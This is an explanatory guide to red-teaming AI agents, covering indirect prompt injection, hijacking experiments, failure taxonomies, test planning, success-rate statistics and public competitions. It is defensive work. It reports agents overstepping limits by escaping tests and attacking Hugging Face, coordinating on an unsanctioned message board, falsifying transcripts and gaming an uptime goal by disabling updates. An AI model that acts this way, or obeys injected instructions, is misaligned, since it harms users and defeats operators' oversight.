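# Using AI agent red teaming to harden systems, guide design and support ongoing governance

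## What agent red teaming tests and what its findings can change

Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its failures before criminals exploit them or they cause accidents. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red" team plays the enemy. Security specialists have long tested computer networks this way, and AI companies adopted the method for chatbots, where testers mostly tried to get a model to write something it should refuse to write. An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it use tools and take actions towards a goal, such as sorting a mailbox, approving purchases or installing updates. Agents need wider testing because their actions can do harm that never shows in their text. Testers record each failure as a finding, with its conditions, effect and supporting evidence. The possible responses to a finding depend on which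 part of the agent failed and who controls that part.

### The parts of an agent

An office assistant agent might be able to read one employee's email and cloud files and send messages on the employee's behalf. Asked to summarize the morning's mail, the agent could return an accurate, courteous summary, which is all the employee sees, and during the same run email several of the employee's files to a stranger.

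The model, usually a large language model, only takes in and produces text, so it cannot send an email by itself. The software around it, called the harness, assembles the model's input from standing instructions, the user's request and any other material the task needs, then reads the output. If the output contains a request to use a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the input and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model produces a final reply. Tools are functions the harness can run, such as searching the mailbox, opening a file or sending a message. Memory stores notes from one step or session for use in later ones. Permissions determine which accounts, files and recipients the tools can reach.

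So the stranger received the files because the model output a request to send them, the harness passed the request on, the email tool worked as designed and the permissions allowed messages to any address. Changing any one of these could have prevented the harm, though the changes differ a good deal in cost and reliability.

How much damage a compromised agent can do depends mostly on its permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom give a hypothetical but ordinary example in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, at launch. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to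 alter contracts and approve payments. These actions trigger no alerts and look legitimate in the audit logs because a trusted agent carried them out. The organisation had given the agent far more access than its task needed, so the attack could work even if the model was not unusually easy to manipulate.

### Testing answers and testing actions

In a model-level test, the tester sends prompts to the model and grades the replies. The office assistant would pass because its summary was accurate and polite. In a system-level test, the tester runs the whole agent with its tools and permissions in place, then inspects the sent mail, files and accounts, where the assistant's failure is clear.

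Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, separate model output, agent decision and agent action. The terms are their own working vocabulary, but they fit this case well. The summary is output, the choice to use the email tool is a decision, and the delivered message is an action, the only one of the three that gave the files to a stranger.

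Grading the model alone can also exaggerate a danger. Suppose the model tries to send the same message to the stranger, but the permissions allow email only to colleagues. A model-level test counts this as a failure, while a system-level test records a blocked attempt. Both results are worth keeping. The blocked attempt shows that a single control prevented the loss, which is useful to know before relaxing that control for convenience. Model-level tests are also cheaper to repeat, and a buyer can use them to compare models before building an agent.

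AgentDojo, an open-source test framework from researchers at ETH Zurich, scores agents by their actions. It simulates four settings (an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack and banking), each with its own tools. In every scenario, a user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the data it encounters while working contains an attack directing it to do a harmful one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the harmful task, however well it does the rest of its work. In experiments described on its *Technical Blog*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) added tasks with more serious consequences: running a program from an untrusted source, sending out a user's cloud files in bulk and emailing deceptive links to everyone the user was due to meet. CAISI could frequently get the agent to carry out all three types. The tools and data were simulated, so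 these results show how readily a model in a standard harness follows hostile instructions, but not what a particular company's own agent can reach.

A tester also needs evidence that does not come from the agent. ASD's ACSC warns that agents can misrepresent their actions, and that tools may operate outside what the organisation monitors. The mail server's records are therefore better evidence of whether the office assistant sent any files than the assistant's own answer. The test should also cover the controls. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), advises developers to red-team control measures before deploying them.

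### How data becomes an instruction

One explanation for the office assistant's behaviour is that one of that morning's emails contained hostile instructions. In this kind of attack, which security specialists call indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email, a file or a web page. If the agent follows them, the attacker has hijacked it. The attacker doesn't need a password or access to the agent if the agent reads an inbox that accepts outside email.

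The weakness comes from how the harness passes text to the model. CAISI explains that current agents generally have to combine the developer's trusted instructions with the data for the task in one input. The model receives the standing instructions, the employee's request and the text of forty emails together. Developers can label the parts and train the model to give the labels weight, but the model still has to judge from the text which sentences to obey and which to treat only as content. An attacker exploits this by writing content that resembles an instruction. CAISI places the problem in an old family of security flaws, in which a system fails to separate commands from data. In a well-known database version, text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers largely fixed that flaw by sending commands and data separately, but agents have no equally firm separation inside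 the model.

Attackers can also plant instructions in sources other than email. ASD's ACSC notes that a web search adds outside text to the model's input, and a tool can return instructions along with its results. Each new data source gives an attacker another place to insert instructions. Filters that look for hostile instructions help, but the agencies say such input controls only partly mitigate the risk. Testing against a fixed list of known attacks is also a weak guide to how well a defence works. In CAISI's tests, new attacks developed against one 2024 model succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing attack.

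### Failures with and without an attacker

The office assistant could also have sent the files without any hostile message in the mailbox. The employee might once have asked it to "keep the client informed", and it picked the wrong client and attached too much. The stranger receives the same files, but the cause and the remedy are different.

ASD's ACSC gives a clearer example of an agent that oversteps without an attacker. An organisation tells an agent to maximise a system's uptime, and the agent disables security updates because they cause restarts. It meets its target but leaves the system open to attack. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. A filter for hostile instructions would not prevent this, because the agent received none. Denying the agent permission to change update settings would, and it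 would also stop an attacker from using the agent to turn updates off.

Testers look for manipulation and overstepping in different ways. To test for manipulation, a tester acts as the attacker and plants hostile material where the agent will read it. To test for overstepping, a tester gives the agent ordinary work, perhaps with an obstacle in the way or an instruction that leaves room for a bad shortcut, and watches whether it stays within its limits. An organisation that tests only for manipulation learns little about failures like the uptime agent's.

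US agencies have formally distinguished the two, in documents whose titles may confuse newcomers by using "SI" for "AI". On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). "Super Intelligence", or "SI", became the preferred term in official federal documents and communications (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*), and some federal agencies were still writing "AI" in December (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). AI developers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but in a federal title "Super Intelligence" means AI. NIST's (2026) draft classification of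 attacks on "Agentic SI Systems", open for comment until 18 December, therefore concerns agents of the kind already used in offices.

In October 2026 NIST, NSA and CISA defined a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These are the limits, explicit or implicit, that the operator set to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. An incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, even if it affects no one outside. A near-miss is an occurrence that stopped short of a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. The agencies also set out ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they say the practices may also suit deployers.

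The definition depends mainly on the word "uninstructed", which means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the action. The agencies count actions caused by a prompt injection or a backdoored model (one deliberately altered to misbehave) as instructed. If a hostile email made the office assistant send the files, the event is not a control incident under this definition, but it is still a breach of confidentiality and fits the older federal definition of a cybersecurity incident. If the assistant sent the files without such prompting, in breach of a limit on its task, the event may well be a control incident. An organisation cannot tell which occurred from the sent message alone, so it needs a record of everything the agent read before it acted.

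The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without direction from anyone. A control incident need not involve computer security, for instance when an agent makes an unauthorised payment or moves physical equipment.

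Some cases are hard to classify under this definition. The uptime agent probably falls within it, since an operator who asks for uptime implicitly expects security updates to continue, but a manager could argue that nobody had set that limit. "Significant" has no fixed threshold, and the agencies list severity scores among the areas for future work. An organisation that adopts the terms will have to write its own examples to go with them.

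### From a finding to a decision

A finding leads to a safer agent only if someone acts on it, and three parties share that work. The model developer trains the model. The product builder puts the model in a harness, adds tools and sells or supplies the result. The deploying organisation connects the agent to its own data and accounts and uses it. One company can hold two or all three of these roles. For example, a bank that builds an agent on a purchased model is both product builder and deploying organisation.

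The work runs as a cycle of eight steps.

| Step | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Choose the harms to look for and set limits on the test | The deploying organisation sets the scope; the product builder and model developer give any access and consent the test needs |
| Test | Attack the agent, give it ordinary work and record findings | Each party tests the part it controls; the deploying organisation tests the agent in its own setting |
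| Rank | Put the findings in order of urgency | The deploying organisation, which knows what the agent can reach |
| Repair | Change the agent already in use | Whichever party controls the part that failed |
| Redesign | Change the structure that made the failure possible | The product builder, or the deploying organisation where access is the cause |
| Monitor | Watch the agent's actions in daily use | The deploying organisation, with logs from the product builder |
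| Retest | Rerun past findings and try new attacks after a change | The party that made the change, and the deploying organisation before it relies on it |
| Decide | Accept the remaining risk, restrict the agent or withdraw it | A named person in the deploying organisation |

The model developer can train the model to resist injected instructions, which helps every customer, but it cannot see what each customer has connected to the model or revoke permissions a customer has granted. The product builder can hold any message to a new outside address until a person approves it, separate the tool that reads mail from the tool that sends it, and log the use of both. Unless the builder also trains the model, it cannot change how the model handles instructions, and it does not know which of a customer's files would do the most harm if lost. The deploying organisation knows which files those are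 and controls the accounts, so it can immediately confine the office assistant to one folder or remove its ability to send mail. It usually cannot alter the model or the harness, so it depends on a supplier to fix faults in either.

Published guidance divides these duties in more than one way. ASD's ACSC directs its design advice mainly at agent developers and its advice on daily operation at vendors and operators. The report from NIST's May 2026 workshop on AI incidents, which NIST announced that November in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still lists the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users among the matters to clarify. Until those are clarified, the parties have to settle in their contracts who repairs what. If its contract does not oblige the product builder to help with repairs, a deploying organisation can respond to a fault in the harness only by narrowing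 the agent's access or switching the agent off.

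## Planning a test that is safe and produces usable findings

Planning starts with a decision that someone in the organisation is about to make. For the office assistant, this might be whether it may email people outside the company without human approval (a control that blocks a specified action until a person agrees). Testers can then work out which tools to attack and which results would matter. A request to find out whether the assistant "is secure" doesn't help them choose, and can easily produce a list of oddities that nobody has to act on.

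It also helps to write down beforehand which results would lead to which choice. Milliman's *Securing AI agents* (2026) describes a test in which the consulting firm built a fictional travel assistant, limited to holidays in Cornwall, and had the security company DeepKeep attack it. Milliman then tested DeepKeep's filter for incoming messages against agreed limits, which required it to miss fewer than 10% of attacks and block fewer than 10% of legitimate requests. The filter passed, missing 6% and wrongly blocking 4%. Writing down specific limits makes them easier to challenge. For example, one can object that 10% is far too lax for an agent that strangers can attack as often as they like.

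### Assets, attackers and versions

Once the decision is settled, the planners list what the agent can reach and do, with the worst plausible outcome beside each item. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, does this for a research assistant that searches documents and the web and then writes a report. The assistant's tools can only search, so the paper includes no scenarios in which an attacker misuses a tool to change something. For the office assistant, sending mail would be near the top of the list. The list should also include harm that can happen without an attacker. In one of the paper's examples, an agent cancels a doctor's appointment after a user asks it to plan an efficient day.

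The plan then has to state who the attacker is and what they can access. For high-risk deployments, the survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording whether the attacker is an insider or an outsider, which tools the attacker can use, how far testers may deceive staff, and what counts as success. These assumptions shape the scenarios. For example, an employee has no reason to steal their own files through the assistant, so data theft belongs in the tests where hostile material arrives from outside. In one of Milliman's examples, the attacker was a hotel owner with no unusual access, who edited only the hotel's own database entry. When a customer later asked the travel assistant an ordinary question, a false notice in that entry led it to say that the competing hotels had lost their licences.

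A test can also assume that the attacker knows too much or too little. In *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, Zhu and Yang (2026) give their attacker a single chance to plant material and no control once the agent starts work. But their red team knows in advance which series of tool calls would cause the harm. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses. Many real attackers would know less, however, so the success rate is a poor forecast of how often attacks will work in practice.

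Finally, the plan specifies the version under test: the model release, the standing instructions, the tools, the permissions and the contents of memory. These details can greatly affect the results. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's measured tendency to compromise the infrastructure around a cybersecurity test could drop more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production harness and instructions.

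The safest way to begin is to test a copy of the agent on invented data. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* suggests a later stage called shadow mode, in which the agent works on real inputs while software blocks any action that would write to an outside system or could not be undone. Real inputs are messier than invented ones, so shadow mode can expose privacy leaks that the first stage would miss.

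### Using published lists of failures

Planners can check their scenarios against published taxonomies, which classify known failures. Microsoft's AI Red Team released one for agents in April 2025, based largely on interviews and forecasts. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes seven categories the team added in June 2026, after a year of attacking deployed systems. The table sets these categories beside the nearest entries in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security standards. The two lists divide the subject differently, so the matches are approximate.

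| Category Microsoft added | What goes wrong | Nearest OWASP entry |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A third-party component, such as a plugin or prompt template, contains wording that changes the agent's behaviour | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task quietly redirect the agent to another end | Agent goal hijack |
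| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and another agent accepts the claim unchecked | Identity and privilege abuse; insecure inter-agent communication |
| Computer-use visual attack | Screen content that looks harmless to people carries instructions for an agent that operates the screen | No specific entry |
| Session context contamination | Material introduced early in a session biases later steps, though no single step looks wrong | Memory and context poisoning |
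| MCP and plugin abuse | A tool server or plugin exploits the trust built into the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, or a similar protocol | Tool misuse and exploitation |
| Capability and architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, instructions or approval rules, which helps an attacker plan | No specific entry |

OWASP (2025) released its list that December with input from more than 100 contributors. Four of its ten entries have no close match among Microsoft's additions: code that runs where it should not, a fault that spreads across agents and tools, pressure on users to approve something unsafe, and "rogue" agents that act well outside their intended scope. OWASP calls the list "a clear starting point", which seems about right. Milliman sorted its findings by OWASP entry, and some of the labels fit badly. For example, it filed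 the travel assistant's disclosure of a database query and internal calls under the exploitation of human trust, when Microsoft's disclosure category would have fitted much better. A poor label does little harm if the team only wants to check its coverage, but it could mislead an engineer looking for the cause.

ATLAS, a catalogue from the US non-profit MITRE, organises attacks by the attackers' aims, called tactics, and their methods, called techniques. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) describes it as a complement to MITRE's broader ATT&CK catalogue, focused on AI systems. The November 2025 release had 16 tactics and 84 techniques, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, and MITRE added more in February 2026. Because ATLAS separates aims from methods, a team can use it to map an attack from first access to final damage. MITRE (2026) did this with incidents involving OpenClaw,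 an open-source agent system, to look for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers repeatedly depend on. A team with a small budget could test those first. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 release* (2026) also describes playbooks for imitating attacks on AI systems, beginning with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots.

Microsoft says its taxonomy is for threat modelling, not a compliance checklist. For each category, the team asks whether the failure could happen in its system, under what conditions, and which control would prevent or detect it. The office assistant doesn't operate a screen, so its team can rule out visual attacks in one written sentence. However, for agents that touch production data or outside surfaces, Microsoft wants four of the new categories treated as mandatory: visual attacks, session contamination, disclosure and goal hijacking. It also warns that tests of the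 model alone will miss session contamination, false claims between agents, and chains of actions that get past human approval, the control its testers defeated most consistently. These failures develop over several steps, so testers have to run whole tasks.

The test should also cover ordinary software flaws, because an attacker who can get straight into the server has no need to manipulate the model. Milliman reports that in February 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into McKinsey's internal AI platform in under two hours and obtained 46.5 million chat messages and the credentials of 57,000 users. The platform had 22 access points that required no login, and the agent exploited a decades-old flaw in which a database runs typed text as a command. Microsoft reports that an audit of OpenClaw shortly after its January 2026 launch found 512 vulnerabilities, and that more than 1,800 exposed installations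 leaked keys and credentials within a week. In 2025, researchers and vendors published 99 numbered vulnerabilities in software related to MCP. A conventional security test of logins, stored credentials and connectors should therefore accompany the attacks on the agent's behaviour.

### Choosing the testers

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends automated testing for breadth and human testers for depth. Automated testers can run the same attacks after every change, so they are the natural choice for comparing versions. The better ones also learn from failed attempts. Zhu and Yang's tester measures how far each attempt moves the agent along a harmful series of actions and uses that to improve the next attempt. In the Slack setting of AgentDojo, it succeeded 77.1% of the time, against 58.3% for the strongest other automated method tested.

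Automated testing has drawbacks that are easy to underestimate. Agents are slower and use more computing power than chatbots, so Ghosh and colleagues consider methods that need very large numbers of attempts unsustainable for systems like theirs. Automated tools also test only for harms that someone has defined as goals, so they miss harms nobody thought of. Zhu and Yang point out that some agents have low attack success rates and look safe because they can't complete multi-step tasks, harmful or otherwise. Testers should therefore report how well the agent does its legitimate work alongside the attack results.

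Human testers are better than automated tools at noticing an odd reply and following it up over several turns. But they are expensive, cover fewer cases and rarely repeat an attack exactly, which makes their results harder to compare over time. In Milliman's exercise, DeepKeep used an automated agent for attacks at scale, while its researchers handled the trickier conversations by hand. Ghosh and colleagues had people write the first attacks for each scenario, to confirm that the goal was attainable and that they could grade the result, and then used software to generate variants. Without that first step, a run of failed attacks might mean only that the scenario was impossible.

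A public competition opens a copy of the agent to outside participants, often for prize money, and can attract many more styles of attack than one team would think of. But participants go after what the rules reward, so a dull but costly failure, such as a wrong payment to a real supplier, may get little attention. The organiser also needs a copy that participants can break without doing real harm, and must assume that they will keep any attacks they find. A competition may suit a model developer or the maker of a widely sold product, but it makes much less sense for a company's internal purchasing agent.

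Organisations also need to choose between internal and external testers. An internal team can read the code, inspect each component and test again later, but it may share the builders' assumptions and report to the manager who wants to launch. DeepKeep, an external tester, worked only through the travel assistant's public access point and did not see its code, so it could more easily show that controls failed than explain why. DeepKeep also supplied the filter that Milliman tried afterwards, and a buyer should take that commercial interest into account. One workable arrangement is for the internal team to test continually and for external testers to test before major decisions, with enough access to check what the internal team has told them.

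### Finding the component that failed

Suppose testers plant a document containing hostile instructions in a company's library, and the research assistant's report shows no sign of them. The model may have resisted the instructions, or the search step may never have retrieved the document, in which case the test did not measure the model's resistance.

Ghosh and colleagues remove this ambiguity by testing at separate points of the workflow. They treat the agent as a set of connected parts, insert hostile material directly into the text passing from one part to the next, and inspect the output of every later part. They call the insertion points injection probes and the inspection points evaluation probes. Each test definition lists the insertion point, the inspection points, the attacker's objective, the scoring method and the expected output to score against. They store the attack separately,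 so the team can try new attacks without redefining the test.

One team's AI research assistant summarizes its sources, refines the summary and then finalizes the report. The team wrote 22 scenarios, prepared 21 attacks for each and ran every attack five times, for a total of 2,310 runs. They scored each run after each of the three stages, from 0 for no effect to 1 for complete success, which produced 6,930 scores. Hostile material planted in documents or search results scored an average of 0.38 after the first stage but only 0.17 in the final report. The average for hostile requests typed by the user went from 0.42 to 0.44.

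So the later stages removed much of the effect of planted material but did not reduce the effect of a hostile user. Another round of rewriting would be a poor way to address that problem, and Ghosh and colleagues suggest checking the user's input and the final report instead. They describe the change from 0.42 to 0.44 as a possible amplification, but the difference is small. Another model scored many of the outputs, and its scores exactly matched human labels only 76.8% of the time in a sample of 99, so it is safer to read the change as no improvement.

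Averages can also hide attacks that work. Attacks succeeded at least once in 19 of the 22 scenarios. When the team added written instructions to the final stage to counter one group of attacks, the average score fell by about half, but at least one attack still succeeded completely in every scenario in that group.

Inserting material halfway through skips obstacles that a real attacker would face, so the score measures what happens once hostile text gets past the search step, but not how often it would get past. A few end-to-end tests can estimate that. The research assistant runs its steps in a fixed order, which makes probes fairly easy to place. An agent that chooses its own tools will need more inspection points. A company buying an agent will usually need the product's builder to install them, so it should ask for that access before signing the contract.

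### Protecting other systems from the test

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies lost control of tests. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had escaped test environments and hacked real organisations and websites. Many of the companies' own researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred. That range is a guess, and its width suggests that monitoring was poor.

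In the best-documented case, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a July cybersecurity evaluation in which OpenAI had them exploit software flaws. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, all meant to be isolated from one another, communicated on an unsanctioned message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim was apparently to learn how the evaluation scored its tasks. According to OpenAI, the agents obtained limited private data and took full control of one of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI later paused some training.

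METR, an independent evaluation group, worked under constraints that any outside reviewer might face. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates the review covered and could remove non-public information from the published report. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to analyse it. METR still stands by its conclusions and says the report notes anything important that OpenAI removed.

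OpenAI says it had not applied its production protections to the evaluation, and the monitors that read a model's reasoning were not running. It also says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible but somewhat generous, since the company had improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident. An internal team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp the significance of these signs, and the evaluations resumed.

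The tasks added to the danger. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. Planners can reduce this danger by checking that each task has a solution and giving the agent a permitted way to report a broken task and stop.

The voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA address many of these gaps. The agencies recommend least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. Where possible, testers should use infrastructure once and then discard it, and confine communication between agents to intended channels. They should limit network access to an approved list of destinations and route it through a monitored gateway. The agencies also advise testers to assume that agents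 will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup, and to build a way to stop the agents quickly.

The agencies want every agent to receive written instructions that state the scope of its task and any limits or rules of engagement. These make a breach easier to recognise, but instructions alone won't contain an agent. METR found agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face after recognising that it was outside their assigned task, so the technical barriers have to hold even when an agent disregards its instructions.

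The same agencies want both people and AI systems to attack the control measures, but say organisations should use AI testers only where actions outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems. An AI tester could therefore attack an isolated copy of the purchasing agent, but should not work through a live connection to the systems that run a power station. The agencies leave AI red teaming of critical systems for future work.

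The safeguards for testing an office assistant can be fairly modest. The testers can use invented files, temporary accounts and a mail server that cannot deliver outside the test network. The plan should state who can stop the test, who must approve a restart and when stopping is compulsory. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A smaller organisation without round-the-clock staff might run its tests only while the person who can stop them is at work.

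### Writing a finding that others can use

Milliman's published summary gives each finding a number, a short description and an OWASP category. That is enough for an overview, but engineers need more detail to fix the problems. In one finding, the travel assistant confirmed that it had added a free night to a booking. An engineer needs to know whether the booking record changed, because a false confirmation and an unauthorised discount call for different repairs. Two other findings involve a new column in the hotel database, so one restriction on database access might fix both. Milliman's full report includes traces and steps for reproducing each finding, which would help answer such questions.

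The table shows a record for the office assistant, with invented details. The risk owner is the named person who accepts or refuses the risk that remains after repairs.

| Field | Example entry | Main user |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Model release, instructions, tools and permissions on 2 November | Engineer |
| Assumed attacker | An outsider who can email the employee | Risk owner |
| Attack class and entry point | Indirect prompt injection in an incoming email | Engineer |
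| Limit broken | No company files to outside addresses | Risk owner |
| Observed action | The assistant emailed three files to an unknown address | All three |
| Attempts and successes | 6 successes in 40 attempts | Risk owner |
| Controls along the way | The input filter missed the email; no approval step existed; the mail tool sent the message | Engineer |
| Evidence | Test mail server log, full run trace and everything the assistant had read | Engineer |
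| Detection | No alert; the first visible sign was an attachment to a new address | Monitoring team |
| Possible effect | Disclosure of client contracts, which nobody could reverse | Risk owner |
| Repair and responsible party | The deploying organisation blocks outside mail now; the product builder adds human approval | Risk owner |
| Retest | Repeat the 40 attempts and add new variants after the repair | Engineer |

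The evidence field lists the mail server's log as well as the run trace because a trace can be wrong. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although each falsification was small.

Testers should also record failed attacks that came close to succeeding. For example, an attack might get the assistant to open the targeted files and draft the message, and fail only because the mail tool rejected the address. A record of that attempt shows how much depends on that one rule, and the monitoring team can use the earlier steps as warning signs. Testers should keep the working attack text in restricted storage and put only a reference to it in the record, because many of the people who need to read the finding don't need a usable attack.

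## Reading the results and ranking the findings

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under stated conditions. In the sample record for the office assistant, 6 of 40 attempts succeeded, a rate of 15%. With only 40 attempts, the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 29%. A better attacker, a different task or a few more tries can change the rate much more than chance would, as a US government experiment found in early 2025.

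### The 2025 hijacking experiment

In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the attack success rate rose from 11% for the strongest existing attack to 81% for the strongest new one. The agent ran on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, which was then among the best models at resisting hijacking in AgentDojo.

CAISI and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI, wrote the new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office workspace and measured them on tasks they had held out. Otherwise, a high score might only have meant that the attacks fitted the tasks used to write them. The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking settings, so a real attacker may not need to know much about an agent's environment.

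The model is now old, so the 81% does not indicate how vulnerable agents on sale today are. The gap between the two results is still useful because both tests used the same model. An organisation that ran only the published attacks would have measured about a seventh of the success rate that skilled attackers achieved.

CAISI also looked separately at five things a hijacked agent might do:

- send an innocuous email to a stranger;
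- download and run a malicious program;
- send a stranger the user's two-factor login code;
- send a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was meeting that day;
- email the user's five largest cloud files to a stranger, delete the originals and demand a ransom.

The five attacks succeeded an average of 57% of the time on a single attempt. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. Both figures come from this experiment, although some later accounts attribute them to a 2026 competition study that CAISI helped to analyse.

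### What repeated attempts reveal

A language model can respond differently to the same input, so an attack that fails once may work on the next try. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 57%, the chance that 25 attempts all fail is 0.43²⁵, which is less than one in a billion. Under these assumptions, CAISI should have measured a success rate of practically 100%.

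CAISI measured a success rate of 57% for one attempt and 80% after 25 attempts. If every attempt had the same 57% chance, the rate after 25 would have been almost 100%, so some of the attacker's tasks must have been much harder to achieve than others. In an invented example, if four of five attacks each worked 71.25% of the time and the fifth never worked, the average success rate would also be 57% for one attempt and 80% after 25. The real pattern was surely messier, and the user's task may have mattered as well as the attacker's. But a manager who saw only the 57% would underestimate the danger from some attacks and overestimate it from others.

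A later model shows the same effect. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, very strong attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If attempts were independent, a 4.7% success rate would give about 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred. That estimate is close for ten attempts but far too high for a hundred, presumably because attacks fail in some scenarios however often they are repeated. Testers should therefore measure repeated attempts directly rather than calculate their success rate from a single-attempt average.

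The right number of attempts depends on how easily the attacker can try again. An outsider can send the office assistant another email with almost no effort, so the success rate after 25 or 100 attempts is realistic. An attacker who has to pose as a new supplier each time and pass the purchasing team's checks will get far fewer tries.

### Two public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) analyses a month-long public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts across 44 simulated deployments to get agents based on 22 models to break their own rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once on every type of violation tested. Hostile material planted in data succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for hostile requests typed by the user.

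Dividing 62,000 successes by 1.8 million attempts gives about 3.4%, but the paper reports an overall average of 12.7%. Much of the difference is probably because the paper divides successes by user sessions, and one session can contain many attempts. Neither figure is wrong, but a reader who compares the 12.7% with a per-attempt rate from another test could be off by a factor of nearly four.

Gray Swan then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks as the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark and ran them against 19 models. One attack per behaviour caused violations in 20% to 60% of the behaviours tested, depending on the model. Ten attacks per behaviour raised this to nearly 100% for most models. Because the attacks had all worked before, the benchmark measured how vulnerable the models were to the strongest known attacks. An average new attempt would have succeeded much less often.

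A second competition, first held in late 2025, focused on indirect prompt injection. Participants attacked agents that used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause the harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against each model.

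The per-attempt attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic's smaller models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, had rates of 1.0% and 1.3%, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 had a rate of 4.8%. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, so even a 0.5% rate means roughly 60 successes. They broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

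The concealment rule makes these rates lower than the rates of harmful action, because an attack counts only if the agent's reply also hides it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the attacker's action in about 16% of attempts, and both carried it out and hid it in the reply in 8.5%. The 16% is arguably more relevant to an organisation that checks its mail logs, and the 8.5% to one that relies on employees to notice something odd in a summary.

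Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of those that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on a strong public model and expect it to work on many weaker ones. When a successful attack on a robust model is published, organisations that deploy agents have good reason to test them promptly, whichever model they use.

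Many attacks failed when the team repeated them on the same model they had previously beaten, so a single failed rerun doesn't show that a flaw has been fixed. An attack that works half the time will fail a single rerun half the time even if nobody has fixed anything, but it will fail five reruns in a row only about 3% of the time.

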